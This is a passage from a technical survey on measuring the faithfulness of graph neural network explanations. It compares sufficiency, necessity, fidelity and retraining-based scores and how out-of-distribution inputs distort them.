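| Comprehensiveness | Removed | Fall in class probability | High |
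| Fidelity+ | Removed | Fall in accuracy or class probability | High |

Kosan and colleagues' Reproducibility+ adds to the confusion, because it concerns a model retrained on the explanations, so the plus refers to keeping the explanation. Even specialists mix up sufficiency and necessity. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) defines a low Fidelity− as a sign of sufficiency. It then reports that its networks do better on Fidelity− than on Fidelity+ and concludes that the explanations are "necessary, rather than sufficient", although by its own definitions they are sufficient rather than necessary.

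The scores also differ in what counts as a change. Christiansen and colleagues check whether the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which requires the true class. *Zorro* compares the new prediction with the model's original one, as do Kosan and colleagues. With two classes the two methods agree, since any change of class is also a change between right and wrong. With three classes they can differ. If the true class is the first, and the model's prediction changes from the second to the third when the explanation is removed, both predictions are wrong, so Christiansen and colleagues' score does not count this change. An explanation is supposed to account for what the model predicted, right or wrong, so the model's own prediction is the better reference.

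Some researchers combine the two scores. The 2022 survey gives the "characterization score", the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

2 · Fidelity+ · (1 − Fidelity−) / (Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity−)

A harmonic mean is zero whenever either part is zero. For the applicant with all four features, {C} has a perfect Fidelity− of 0 but the worst possible Fidelity+, also 0, so its combined score is 0, while {A, C} scores 1. Reporting only the combined score therefore gives no credit to a short, correct and sufficient reason if the prediction had a second reason. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) leaves the choice of criterion open by building three variants of one explainer, which optimise necessity, sufficiency or both.

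### Size and chance

The whole input is always a sufficient explanation, so a sufficiency score cannot be interpreted without knowing the explanation's size. An explainer that returned every edge of every molecule would score 1 in Kosan and colleagues' test, and *Zorro* points out that it would also get the top Fidelity+ score.

The simplest remedy is to compare explainers at equal size, as Kosan and colleagues do with the top-k rule. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) compares its explainer with five others at matched shares of the graph. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* lets the competing explainers select as much as its own or more, so its own can't outperform them just by selecting more.

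Equal size is harder to define when an explainer returns weights and never commits to a set. Rathee and colleagues then measure size by the entropy of the weights, after scaling them to add up to 1:

H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i

If an explainer spreads its weight evenly over k features, H is log k, so e^H works as an effective number of features. The Shapley values for the loan applicant were 5/24 for C, 1/12 each for A and B, and 0 for D. Scaled to sum to 1, they become 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 0, which gives an H of about 1.0 and an effective number of about 2.7 features.

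Even when explanations are the same size, a score needs a baseline. On the loan model, an explainer that returns nothing has a sufficiency of 0.375. The model grants the loan to someone with none of the four features, so the empty explanation gives the right outcome for every applicant the model accepts, which is six of the sixteen possible combinations. A GNN also has to assign some class to a nearly empty graph, so explanations for graphs of that class can score well almost regardless of what they contain.

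Evaluations usually compare an explanation with random selections of the same size. *MEGAN* (2022) introduced such a comparison for models that predict a quantity instead of a class. A fall of 0.8 in a probability is clearly large, because probabilities range from 0 to 1, but a fall of 0.8 in a predicted solubility could be large or trivial. *MEGAN* therefore scores each explanation relative to the average of ten random masks that cover the same share of the graph. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) also includes random scores when it measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency at fixed budgets.

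Explanations can compare poorly with random subgraphs. Christiansen and colleagues tested self-explainable GNNs, which produce an explanation as they make each prediction. GISST learns a weight for every edge, and PIGNN+P matches parts of the graph with learned examples. The table gives some of their results, averaged over five runs. In each cell, the first number is for the network's own explanations and the second is for random subgraphs of the same size.

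| Dataset | Network | Fidelity− (low is good) | Fidelity+ (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules that may cross the blood-brain barrier | PIGNN+P | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| Molecules that may cross the blood-brain barrier | GISST | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| Artificial graphs with a house or a five-node cycle | PIGNN+P | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |
| Artificial graphs classed by combinations of patterns | PIGNN+P | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.54 |

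Only the first row looks like a success. In the second, random subgraphs did slightly better than the network's explanations, but GISST's Fidelity− varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.25) that the difference could easily be due to chance. The third row is a clearer failure. PIGNN+P classified these graphs with 100% accuracy, yet removing its explanations had almost no effect, while removing a random subgraph of the same size changed the prediction half the time. In the last row, the Fidelity+ of 0.54 would look fairly good if there were no random figure to compare it with.

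The random scores in the third row were also 0.50 in every run. A network that put every fragment into the same class would score 0.50 on an evenly split dataset. Deleting parts of a graph creates inputs unlike any in the training data, which can distort the scores. In a test on artificial graphs with known correct explanations, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that Fidelity+ was highest when half the edges of the correct explanation were missing.

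### What GNNX-BENCH measured

Kosan and colleagues plotted sufficiency against the number of edges for seven factual explainers. None performed best on all nine datasets. RCExplainer did very well on Mutag but poorly on IMDB-B and Graph-SST2, and GNNExplainer's results also varied a lot between datasets. Overall, they recommend these two explainers. When they ran only the inductive explainers, and only on graphs from the test set, the results were similar, with PGExplainer consistently behind the others. The overlap between training and scored graphs therefore doesn't seem to explain the main result.

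GNNExplainer had an advantage on this measure because it is fitted to each input and its objective is close to what the sufficiency test measures. Fitting to each input is practical for a user who has to explain a few predictions. Kosan and colleagues recommend RCExplainer for large volumes of new graphs.

Sufficiency can fall as an explanation grows, even though the full graph always scores 1. On Mutag, PGExplainer's sufficiency sometimes fell as it added edges. This can happen because an edge's effect depends on which edges are already there. Suppose a loan applicant has low income, high debt, a default and a guarantor who cancels the default. The model denies her because of her income and debt. If an explainer ranks the default first, the explanation {default} keeps the denial. Adding the guarantor gives {default, guarantor}, for which the model grants the loan, so sufficiency drops from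 1 to 0. It returns to 1 only when both low income and high debt have joined the set. An explainer that gives each feature one fixed score can't represent this, because the guarantor's effect depends on which other features are in the set. Kosan and colleagues explain PGExplainer's dips in the same way. They say that explainers learn an approximation of the GNN's response to sets of edges, and that this approximation is sometimes wrong about the effect of adding one more edge.

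Necessity was low when Kosan and colleagues removed between one and ten edges from the graphs of six datasets, though the share of changed predictions grew with the number removed, as expected. Scores were lowest on Proteins and IMDB-B, whose graphs are so large that ten edges are a small part of them. Kosan and colleagues also note that none of the factual explainers is designed to make the residual graph change class.

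The benchmark gives some support to the second reason, because it also tests an explainer that looks for necessary edges. In its counterfactual mode, RCExplainer searches for edges whose removal changes the prediction. On Mutagenicity it succeeded for about 60% of the test molecules by changing a single bond on average. Most of these molecules therefore have a very small necessary explanation, which a method that ranks bonds by how well they preserve the prediction need not find. On Proteins the same search succeeded for only 4% of the graphs. Low necessity there may have more to do with the GNN's predictions, which are hard to change, than with what the factual explainers select.

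### The same score, read in reverse

These counterfactual results come from the sufficiency formula too, but with the altered graph in place of the explanation subgraph. A counterfactual is supposed to change the class, so a graph that keeps its class is a failure, and a low score is good. Each cell of the table gives sufficiency first and then the average number of edges changed:

| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
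|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 0.40 / 1.1 | 0.90 / 1.0 | 0.55 / 17 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.40 / 1.0 | 0.50 / 2.8 | Out of memory |
| AIDS | 0.91 / 1.0 | 0.98 / 5.3 | 0.84 / 165 |
| Proteins | 0.96 / 1.0 | 1.00 / none found | Out of memory |
| IMDB-B | 0.72 / 1.0 | 0.81 / 8.6 | 0.96 / 219 |
| ogbg-molhiv (molecules) | 0.90 / 1.0 | 0.96 / 10 | Out of memory |

RCExplainer's 0.91 on AIDS means that it found no counterfactual for about 91% of the molecules, though the same score would be excellent for a factual explainer. The 1.0 next to it describes only the remaining 9%, or about 18 of the 200 test molecules. CLEAR has a better (lower) sufficiency on AIDS, 0.84, but it changes 165 edges on average in molecules that have about 16. Kosan and colleagues consider so many changes useless in practice.

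The score also depends heavily on the model being explained. On AIDS, RCExplainer's sufficiency was 0.91 with the usual GNN, a GCN, but 0.93 with a GIN and 0.10 with a GAT. The molecules and the explainer were the same each time, so the score doesn't measure RCExplainer alone.

The artificial graphs with planted patterns gave better results. CF-GNNExplainer failed to change the class for 50% of nodes on one dataset, 37% on another and 9% on the third, and at least 91% of the edges in its counterfactuals belonged to the planted pattern. CF² failed more often on two of the three datasets (76% and 99% of nodes), and only 75%, 14% and 69% of the edges in its counterfactuals on the three datasets belonged to the pattern. Tan and colleagues had found that CF² did better than CF-GNNExplainer, with the factual penalty in CF²'s objective weighted at 0.6. Kosan and colleagues set that weight to 0,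 expecting a purely counterfactual CF² to find counterfactuals more easily. They suspect that the term that keeps explanations small outweighed both the factual and counterfactual penalties, so that changing the balance between them made little difference.

### Trivial explanations

Christiansen and colleagues' results are surprising because self-explainable GNNs seem faithful by construction. In a common design, an extractor q selects a subgraph and a classifier f receives only that subgraph, so the prediction is f(q(G)) and f can't rely on edges outside the subgraph.

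Azzolin and colleagues worked out what such networks learn to select. They analysed the training objectives of four published designs, including GISST, under two idealised assumptions: the classifier is always right, and the extractor either keeps an edge or drops it, with no weights in between. For GISST the objective then reduces to

L + λ · |q(G)| / |E|

where L is the prediction error, |q(G)| is the size of the explanation, |E| is the number of edges in the graph and λ is the price of size. The other objectives reduce to a similar expression. Since L is already at its minimum, the best the network can do is to select the smallest subgraph that keeps the class. Azzolin and colleagues call this a trivial explanation. It is also Kosan and colleagues' definition of a factual explanation, so the results below apply to a perfect post-hoc explainer as well.

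Take a classifier that answers yes if a graph contains at least one edge. For a triangle, any single edge is a trivial explanation. Azzolin and colleagues score it with

Suf = exp(−p), Nec = 1 − exp(−q)

where p is the share of changes to the rest of the graph that alter the prediction, and q is the share of changes to the explanation that do so. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two. Nothing done to the other two edges alters the answer while the chosen edge is present, so p is 0 and Suf is 1. Nothing done to the chosen edge alters it either, because the other two remain, so q and Nec are 0. Faithfulness is therefore zero.

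The edge is a complete and correct reason for the answer, even though its Nec is zero. The only explanation of the triangle with a non-zero Nec is the whole triangle. For a graph with a thousand edges, a "faithful" explanation of the fact that it has an edge would list all thousand. Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation has maximal Suf exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and a non-zero Nec exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant. The second condition is the hitting-set condition of the previous section, which {C} fails because it misses {A, B}. Whenever a prediction has several separate reasons, the smallest sufficient explanation has a Nec of zero, and Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that explanations which cover every reason can be prohibitively large.

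The same paper raises a more serious problem by comparing the first classifier with a second, which answers yes if every node has at least one edge. A single edge with its two endpoints also gets a yes from the second classifier, so for every graph to which both answer yes, they have exactly the same trivial explanations, namely all the single edges. Someone could study all of these explanations without learning which classifier was used. Prime implicants do distinguish the two. On a triangle, the first classifier needs one edge and the second needs two, because with only one edge in place the third node could return without its edges and change the answer to no. Trivial explanations can also fail to identify the reason for a "no". If a graph has three nodes and only two of them are joined, the second classifier answers no because of the isolated node. But any of the three nodes, taken by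 itself, also gets a no, so each of them counts as a trivial explanation.

The problem disappears for an important family of tasks, those in which a graph belongs to a class because it contains a certain pattern and nothing else in the graph can cancel the pattern's effect. For these tasks, a trivial explanation is also a prime implicant. An example would be a GNN that classified a molecule as mutagenic whenever it contained a nitro group on a carbon ring. For other tasks, Azzolin and colleagues propose adding a second channel that applies readable rules to properties that don't depend on how the graph is connected. On three artificial and five real datasets, the combined networks were about as accurate as ordinary self-explainable GNNs, or more accurate.

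Trained networks don't reach the ideal that the proofs assume. A trivial explanation contains no smaller subgraph with the same class, so an ideal network given its own explanation as input would select all of it again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes this test, which compares the edge weights from the two passes. Existing networks fail it. On datasets where people had marked the correct explanation, however, the important edges kept their weights, and the changes were mainly in unimportant edges.

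### Networks trained to give short reasons

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set after training is NP-complete for ordinary neural networks, even in the easiest form of the task, where the other features take fixed values. The probabilistic and robust forms are harder still, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. Approximation doesn't help much, because no known fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of n^0.9 of the smallest size, where n is the number of features. For 1,000 features, that factor is about 500. These are worst-case results, so a practical explainer may do far better on typical inputs, though without a guarantee.

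Bassan and colleagues' alternative is to train the network to supply the set itself. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), gives the network a second output with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input twice, first whole and then with only the explanation intact, and training minimises

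L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

L_pred is the ordinary prediction error, L_faith penalises a second prediction that departs from the first, and L_card is the sum of the explanation scores, which keeps the set small. The features outside the set take fixed, random or adversarial values in the second pass, depending on the kind of sufficiency wanted.

Bassan and colleagues compared the resulting explanations with those of three post-hoc explainers on ordinary networks. Each cell gives the average share of the image in the explanation, followed by the share of explanations that passed the robust test:

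| Method | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% / 97.5% | 20.88% / 86.5% | 20.29% / 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.35% / 98.1% | 0.87% / 84.6% | 0.15% / 77.3% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% / 97.6% | 60.70% / 92.4% | 78.97% / 90.9% |
| SST | 1.42% / 99.3% | 12.99% / 90.4% | 0.46% / 80.9% |

On MNIST, SST has the smallest explanations and the highest pass rate. On CIFAR-10, it does better than Anchors on both measures. On ImageNet, the methods with larger explanations have higher pass rates, so the table can't show that SST chose better pixels than the others. The text results have the same weakness. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, SST's explanations kept the prediction in 96% of cases when a placeholder replaced the other words, compared with 49% for SIS, but they also contained 39% of the words, compared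 with 13% for SIS.

SST's clearest advantage is speed. An ImageNet explanation took about a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with roughly two minutes for Anchors and more than four for the other two methods. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet and about 2 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and the text tasks, it stayed within a point of the original in most settings. Training also takes at least twice as much computation. SST can't explain an existing model, because it produces a new network that relies on fewer features and may reach its predictions differently from the old one.

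A side experiment by Bassan and colleagues gives a good reason to add the random comparison that their main tables lack. They trained a series of digit classifiers with smaller and smaller penalties on explanation size. As the penalty approached zero, the explanations settled at half of the pixels. The choice of pixels was arbitrary, because the explanation scores had hardly moved from their random starting values, but Bassan and colleagues think those pixels were probably still sufficient.

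## What to put in place of the removed parts

A common objection to sufficiency tests is that the model's output on an altered input may reveal little about the explanation. The argument has four steps:

1. To test an explanation subgraph, a researcher runs the GNN on that subgraph alone.
2. The GNN learned from whole graphs, and the subgraph doesn't resemble any of them.
3. Training only corrects the GNN's mistakes on graphs like those in the training data, so its output on anything else may be arbitrary.
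4. The sufficiency score may therefore measure the GNN's reaction to a strange input instead of the quality of the explanation.

Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of a nitro group, an explanation with only two edges, which is much smaller than the molecules the GNN was trained on. Necessity scores have the same problem, because the residual graph can also be out-of-distribution. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary fidelity scores sometimes rated completely random explainers above explainers whose output matched the known correct explanations.

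How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the claim is that a default guarantees a denial, it covers every possible applicant, so an applicant with a default and no other features is a fair test, however rare she is. The objection applies when someone wants to know how the model treats the inputs it normally receives. The Robust Fidelity paper takes this view and defines a good explanation as a small subgraph such that, once you know a graph contains it, the rest of the graph gives almost no further information about the class. There are far too many possible graphs to calculate this directly, so researchers use fidelity scores as a substitute.

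### One fragment under five rules

Suppose a GNN gives a molecule 2 points for each intact nitro group and 0.2 points for each bond, and predicts "mutagenic" at 5 points or more. Every molecule in its training data has between 18 and 24 bonds. The bonds alone contribute 3.6 to 4.8 points, which is below the threshold, and a nitro group raises the total to at least 5.6. On molecules of this size, the GNN therefore predicts "mutagenic" exactly when there is an intact nitro group.

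Now take a molecule with 20 bonds and one nitro group, which scores 6 points. The explainer selects the two bonds between nitrogen and oxygen. Its sufficiency depends on what the researcher does with the other 18 bonds:

| Treatment of the other 18 bonds | Points | Prediction | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them all | 2.4 | Not mutagenic | 0 |
| Keep them, but blank out the atoms outside the nitro group | 6.0 | Mutagenic | 1 |
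| Swap in the rest of another molecule of ordinary size | 5.6 or more | Mutagenic | 1 |
| Delete two at random | 5.6 | Mutagenic | 1 |
| Delete six at random | 4.8 | Not mutagenic | 0 |

The GNN, the molecule and the explanation are the same in every row. Deleting everything else gives what looks like the correct explanation a score of zero, the worst possible, because the fragment loses 3.6 points for its size. The zero does show that the GNN counts bonds, but this makes no difference to someone who only classifies molecules with 18 to 24 bonds.

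### Fixed values and values from the data

The simplest rule is to replace whatever the explanation leaves out with a fixed value. This takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it doesn't address any step of the objection. *GInX-Eval* (2023) notes that GNN researchers either delete the unwanted parts or set their weights to zero, and that this favours parts far from the chosen baseline. If the baseline is zero, for example, replacing a feature already close to zero hardly changes the input, so the feature looks unimportant. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) adds that a vector of zeros, a common baseline for images, doesn't seem reasonable for graphs. In a molecule, it can represent an atom that belongs to no element, which is impossible, whereas a black pixel can occur in a photograph.

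Drawing the replacements from real data makes the test input less unusual, which weakens the objection that the GNN was not trained on anything similar. It can also change the result a lot. Low income alone preserved the loan applicant's denial in 75% of random completions. If low income and high debt always occurred together in the bank's records, every completion drawn from those records would include high debt, and the figure would be 100%. The increase would come from a pattern in the data, since the model would be unchanged and would still grant a loan to someone with low income and no other features.

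Removed parts are harder to replace in graphs, because a graph has no fixed slots to refill. One method keeps the explanation and swaps the rest of the graph for the corresponding part of another one, but the join between the two may still differ from the graphs the GNN was trained on. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) stays closer to the original input. To judge an explanation of one node's class, it makes tiny changes to the node's features or rewires its edges with a small probability, and compares the model's predictions with those based on the explanation. The GNN should be more reliable on these inputs, but this method doesn't test what would happen if most of the graph changed.

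### Removing only some of the edges

Robust Fidelity avoids showing the GNN a bare fragment. It keeps the explanation along with a random selection of the other edges, or it removes a random selection of the explanation's edges from the full graph:

Fid−(α₂) = average of P(y | G) − P(y | explanation plus random other edges)

Fid+(α₁) = average of P(y | G) − P(y | G minus random explanation edges)

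Here y is the graph's class, α₂ is the probability of keeping each edge outside the explanation, and α₁ is the probability of removing each edge inside it. Setting α₂ to 0 and α₁ to 1 gives the ordinary fidelity scores. With α₂ at 1 and α₁ at 0, the GNN receives the original graph, so its input is not out-of-distribution, but every explanation scores 0. The Robust Fidelity paper sets α₂ to 0.9 and α₁ to 0.1 and takes 50 samples.

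Its theoretical analysis assumes that a GNN becomes less reliable with each edge that separates the input from typical graphs. On a graph d edges away, the trained GNN agrees with the best possible classifier with probability (1/(d+1))^δ, where δ controls how fast reliability falls. With δ = 1, the two agree half the time at one edge away and a tenth of the time at nine. Under this assumption, small deletions are much safer than large ones.

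The paper tested the scores on four datasets with known correct explanations. It damaged those explanations by removing correct edges and adding wrong ones, then checked whether the scores got worse as the damage increased. The table shows the rank correlation between Fid− and the amount of damage, where a correlation of 1 is ideal. Each cell gives the correlation for the ordinary score first, then for the robust score.

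| Dataset | GCN | GIN |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with cycles attached | −0.21 / 0.99 | −0.23 / 1.00 |
| Trees with grids attached | 0.46 / 1.00 | −1.00 / −0.99 |
| Random graphs with one of two patterns | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Mutagenic molecules | −0.28 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 |

The improvement is large in several cases, but both scores rank the explanations backwards for the GIN on trees with grids. The paper suggests that the network may generalise poorly on this task. Partial deletion can't help if the model is unreliable even on slightly altered graphs.

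Fidelity scores ignore the size of an explanation, so the paper calculated each of these correlations with the share of added wrong edges held fixed. The near-perfect results therefore show that the robust scores detect missing correct edges, but not that they penalise added wrong ones.

Partial deletion also narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad explanations. Suppose the explainer for the toy molecule picks two irrelevant carbon bonds, and the test deletes two of the other 18 bonds at random. Both nitrogen-oxygen bonds survive in 78% of draws, so this worthless explanation gets a sufficiency of 0.78.

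Proszewska and Siddharth's evaluation framework, AIM, also tests explanations inside larger subgraphs. If c is the class the model predicts for the whole graph G, Proszewska and Siddharth define two checks:

- Sufficiency: draw a random subgraph S of G that contains the explanation, and check whether f(S) = c.
- Necessity: draw a random subgraph S of G that doesn't contain the explanation, and check whether f(S) ≠ c.

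They compare classes instead of probabilities because AIM is meant for comparisons between models, whose raw outputs may be on different scales. Their survey of earlier work lists 16 papers that measured sufficiency, 14 of which didn't account for out-of-distribution inputs.

The necessity check is ambiguous. Proszewska and Siddharth describe it as using subgraphs without the nodes in the explanation, but their formula only requires that the subgraph S doesn't contain the whole explanation. If the explanation has ten nodes, a subgraph with nine of them satisfies the formula but not the description. The definitions also don't specify how much of the rest of the graph S should keep. A uniform draw from all the node sets that contain the explanation would drop half of the other nodes on average. AIM instead samples by making random edits to the graph, which Proszewska and Siddharth say is meant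 to reduce the problem, not remove it.

Proszewska and Siddharth applied AIM to five kinds of GNN. A network that compares parts of the input with learned examples did better on sufficiency and necessity than two graph kernel networks, which compare the input with small learned graphs. On mutagenic molecules, however, its explanations overlapped less with the known correct ones (0.65, against 0.76 and 0.80). These results can both be right, since a network can rely on something other than the part a chemist would mark. The sufficiency and necessity scores may be slightly too high for datasets without known explanations, because there they chose the cut-off for important nodes that gave the highest sum of the two scores. They used AIM's results to design xGKN, a kernel network that they report stays accurate and is easier to explain.

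### Training a substitute model on incomplete inputs

Zheng and colleagues have two objections to Robust Fidelity. A classifier may give unreliable outputs even after a small change, and removing a fixed share of a very large explanation still removes a lot of the input. Because the original model may not have been trained on incomplete inputs, their method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes a copy on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of the whole, and runs the test on that copy. The test also removes no more than β of the input. If β is 10% and an image has 1,000 pixels, the limit is 100 pixels. A test that would have removed half of a 400-pixel explanation then removes only a quarter of it.

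The same copy works for every explainer. Because the missing parts are chosen at random, they can't leak hints about the class. Such leaks can happen when researchers retrain a model on inputs that an explainer has altered.

Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on images, time series and text. They added increasing amounts of noise to explanations, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse, and checked whether each score recovered the order. For one explainer on small photographs, the removal score should have had a correlation of −1 with the true order. The correlation was 0.81 under ordinary fidelity, 0.20 under Robust Fidelity and −0.60 under F-Fidelity. But when they kept only the explanation instead of removing it, all three methods had a perfect correlation of 1. On sensor data from boilers, the keep-only correlations were 0.22, 0.53 and 0.86, in the same order. So the damage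 from strange inputs varies with the data and with whether the explanation is removed or kept, and an ordinary sufficiency score sometimes ranks explanations correctly.

A score computed on a substitute model may not hold for the original. If a copy of the toy GNN were trained on molecules with enough bonds missing, it might stop counting bonds. The nitro group would then pass the deletion test on the copy but still fail it on the original GNN.

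### Strange inputs inside the explainer

An explainer can run into the same problem before anyone evaluates its output. While GNNExplainer adjusts its bond weights, the GNN is processing molecules with fractional bonds, such as 0.3 or 0.7 of a bond, which don't exist in its training data. The explainer may therefore learn weights that exploit how the GNN responds to fractional bonds, even if the final explanation contains only whole ones.

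*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) identifies one way these weights distort the result. An edge with weight ρ multiplies the message that passes along it by ρ, so the message gets shorter as well as less influential. Each further layer shrinks the messages again. In a simple network that only adds and rescales messages, a weight of 0.5 on every edge leaves messages at half their original length after one layer, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. If the prediction changes, the cause may be lost information from particular edges or just the overall drop in size.

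To rule out bad explanations as the cause, Luo and colleagues applied the weights using known correct explanations. The GNN's internal representation of the graph still moved away from the original. They propose adding noise instead of shrinking the message m:

new message = √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

where ε has the same length as m but a random direction. At ρ = 1 the message is intact, and at ρ = 0 it is pure noise. On average the squared length stays the same, because the two parts contribute ρ and 1 − ρ of it and the cross term averages to zero.

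Their explainer, NICE, searches for a small amount of restoration that keeps the original prediction despite the noise, and penalises predictions that vary between noise samples. It then scores each edge by its contribution to the recovery. Luo and colleagues report that NICE improved average recall of the correct explanation by 8.67% over the best competing method across eight benchmarks. Noise keeps messages at a normal length, but a message in a random direction may still be unlike any in the GNN's training, so noise only partly solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

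### Why the scores are not interchangeable

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, a paper they first posted in 2024, put the competing measures into one formula:

Suf(R) = average of d(f(G), f(G′)), with G′ drawn from p_R

R is the explanation, p_R is a probability distribution over altered graphs that still contain R, and d measures how much the output changes. A raw score of 0 is perfect. Ordinary Fidelity− puts all the probability on R alone, while Robust Fidelity spreads it over graphs with some of the other edges missing. Another measure keeps every edge but sets the irrelevant features to zero.

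Azzolin and colleagues prove that changing p_R can move a score across the whole range of d. If an explanation scores perfectly under one rule but some graph containing it gets a very different prediction, a rule that puts all its probability on that graph gives the explanation the worst possible score. The toy molecule's score changes like this when the rule changes from deleting two bonds to deleting all 18.

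They also compared three GNNs on artificial graphs under two rules. One rule swapped in material from other graphs and removed random edges, while the other only removed a fixed number of edges. On familiar graphs, a network called LECI scored 81 to GSAT's 78 under the first rule, but 82 to GSAT's 84 under the second. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 1 to 3 points), so they are weaker evidence than the proof.

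Azzolin and colleagues also show that Robust Fidelity+ doesn't penalize explanations for including irrelevant edges. It removes each edge of the explanation with the same probability, so adding irrelevant edges doesn't change the chance of removing a relevant one. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, which is far too many, Robust Fidelity+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21. The score of their proposed alternative fell from 54 to 34. It removes a fixed number of edges, based on the average graph size in the dataset, so irrelevant edges lower the chance of removing a relevant one. If only one edge matters and the test removes one edge at random, the chance of removing the edge that matters is 1 in 2 for a two-edge explanation but 1 in 10 for a ten-edge explanation.

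The choice of d also matters. Some GNNs are injective, meaning they turn different graphs into different internal representations. Azzolin and colleagues show that any deletion shifts these networks' output probabilities at least slightly. If the test allows no shift, the only sufficient explanation of a graph's class is the whole graph, whatever the GNN has learned. A test that only checks whether the predicted class stays the same can accept a smaller explanation.

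Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank could exploit this freedom by choosing a favourable rule and not disclosing it. To interpret a sufficiency score, a reader needs to know what replaced the missing parts, how much of the input changed, whether the test used the original model or a fine-tuned copy, and whether the score is based on classes or probabilities. The reader also needs the explanation's size and the score of a random explanation of that size under the same rule. For the toy molecule, "sufficiency 1" is not enough. A usable report would be: "The original GNN predicted the same class in every draw when we deleted two of the 18 other bonds at random. The explanation has two bonds, and two irrelevant bonds scored 0.78."

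## Reproducibility: retraining on the explanation or on the rest

A researcher who doesn't trust a GNN's output on fragments can train a second GNN on fragments and test that one instead. Kosan and colleagues call this test "reproducibility", a word with three meanings in work on explanations:

- A model trained only on explanations is as accurate as the original model. This is Kosan and colleagues' meaning.
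- An explainer returns the same explanation when someone runs it twice on the same input. Kosan and colleagues count this as stability.
- Other researchers get the same result as a published paper.

Kosan and colleagues' benchmark did not reproduce the advantage over CF-GNNExplainer that Tan and colleagues had reported for CF². They attribute this to the size term in CF²'s objective. But they had also set the weight of CF²'s factual penalty to 0 instead of 0.6, so their experiment shows only that the advantage doesn't carry over to a purely counterfactual setting. Checking the original result would require repeating the experiment with a weight of 0.6.

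### Two ratios from three models

The retraining test goes like this:

1. Train a GNN, Φ, on whole graphs and measure its accuracy on test graphs.
2. Run the explainer on the graphs and keep the k highest-ranked edges of each one as its explanation subgraph.
3. Train a new GNN, Φ_S, on the explanation subgraphs, with the same class labels as before.
4. Train another new GNN, Φ_R, on the residual graphs, again with the same labels.
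5. Measure the accuracy of each new GNN on test graphs of the kind it was trained on, and divide by the accuracy of Φ.

The results are

Reproducibility+ = ACC(Φ_S) / ACC(Φ)

Reproducibility− = ACC(Φ_R) / ACC(Φ)

If the explainer has found what matters, Reproducibility+ should be close to 1 and Reproducibility− should be low. Both ratios describe an explainer's output on a whole dataset, so unlike a sufficiency test, they can't measure the quality of the explanation for a single molecule.

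Kosan and colleagues describe Reproducibility+ as a test of whether the new GNN can still obtain the original predictions, but the formula only divides the new GNN's accuracy by the original's. If both GNNs are right on 80% of graphs but make their mistakes on different ones, the ratio is 1 even though they disagree on 40% of graphs.

### From images to graphs

The idea of retraining comes from image classification. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018; presented at NeurIPS 2019) introduced a test called ROAR ("RemOve And Retrain"). An explainer ranks the pixels of every training and test image. ROAR replaces a share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from random starting values on the altered images, and measures its accuracy on altered test images. The faster the accuracy falls as the share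 grows, the better the ranking. Reproducibility− applies the same idea to graphs.

An experiment with random pixels shows why Hooker and colleagues retrain. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, since the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information.

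They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and ranked the 12 useless ones as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12, or 75% of the features, and began removing the informative ones.

Hooker and colleagues tested explainers on three large image datasets and found that the basic ones did no better than random rankings. Two other methods did much better. Both compute 15 noisy estimates of each pixel's importance, and one averages their squares while the other takes their variance.

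*GInX-Eval* extends the test to graphs. It fine-tunes the existing GNN on graphs that lack the top-ranked edges, at removal levels from 10% to 90%, instead of retraining it from random values. Its score is 1 minus the test accuracy, so a high score means the missing edges were informative. To check the procedure, the paper uses three artificial explainers. "Truth" returns the known correct explanation, "Random" gives edges random scores, and "Inverse" reverses the correct ranking.

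The procedure distinguished Truth, Random and Inverse on artificial graphs with either a house or a grid attached. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply once Truth had removed more than 10% of the edges, began to fall after Random had removed 20%, and didn't fall with Inverse. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell with all three.

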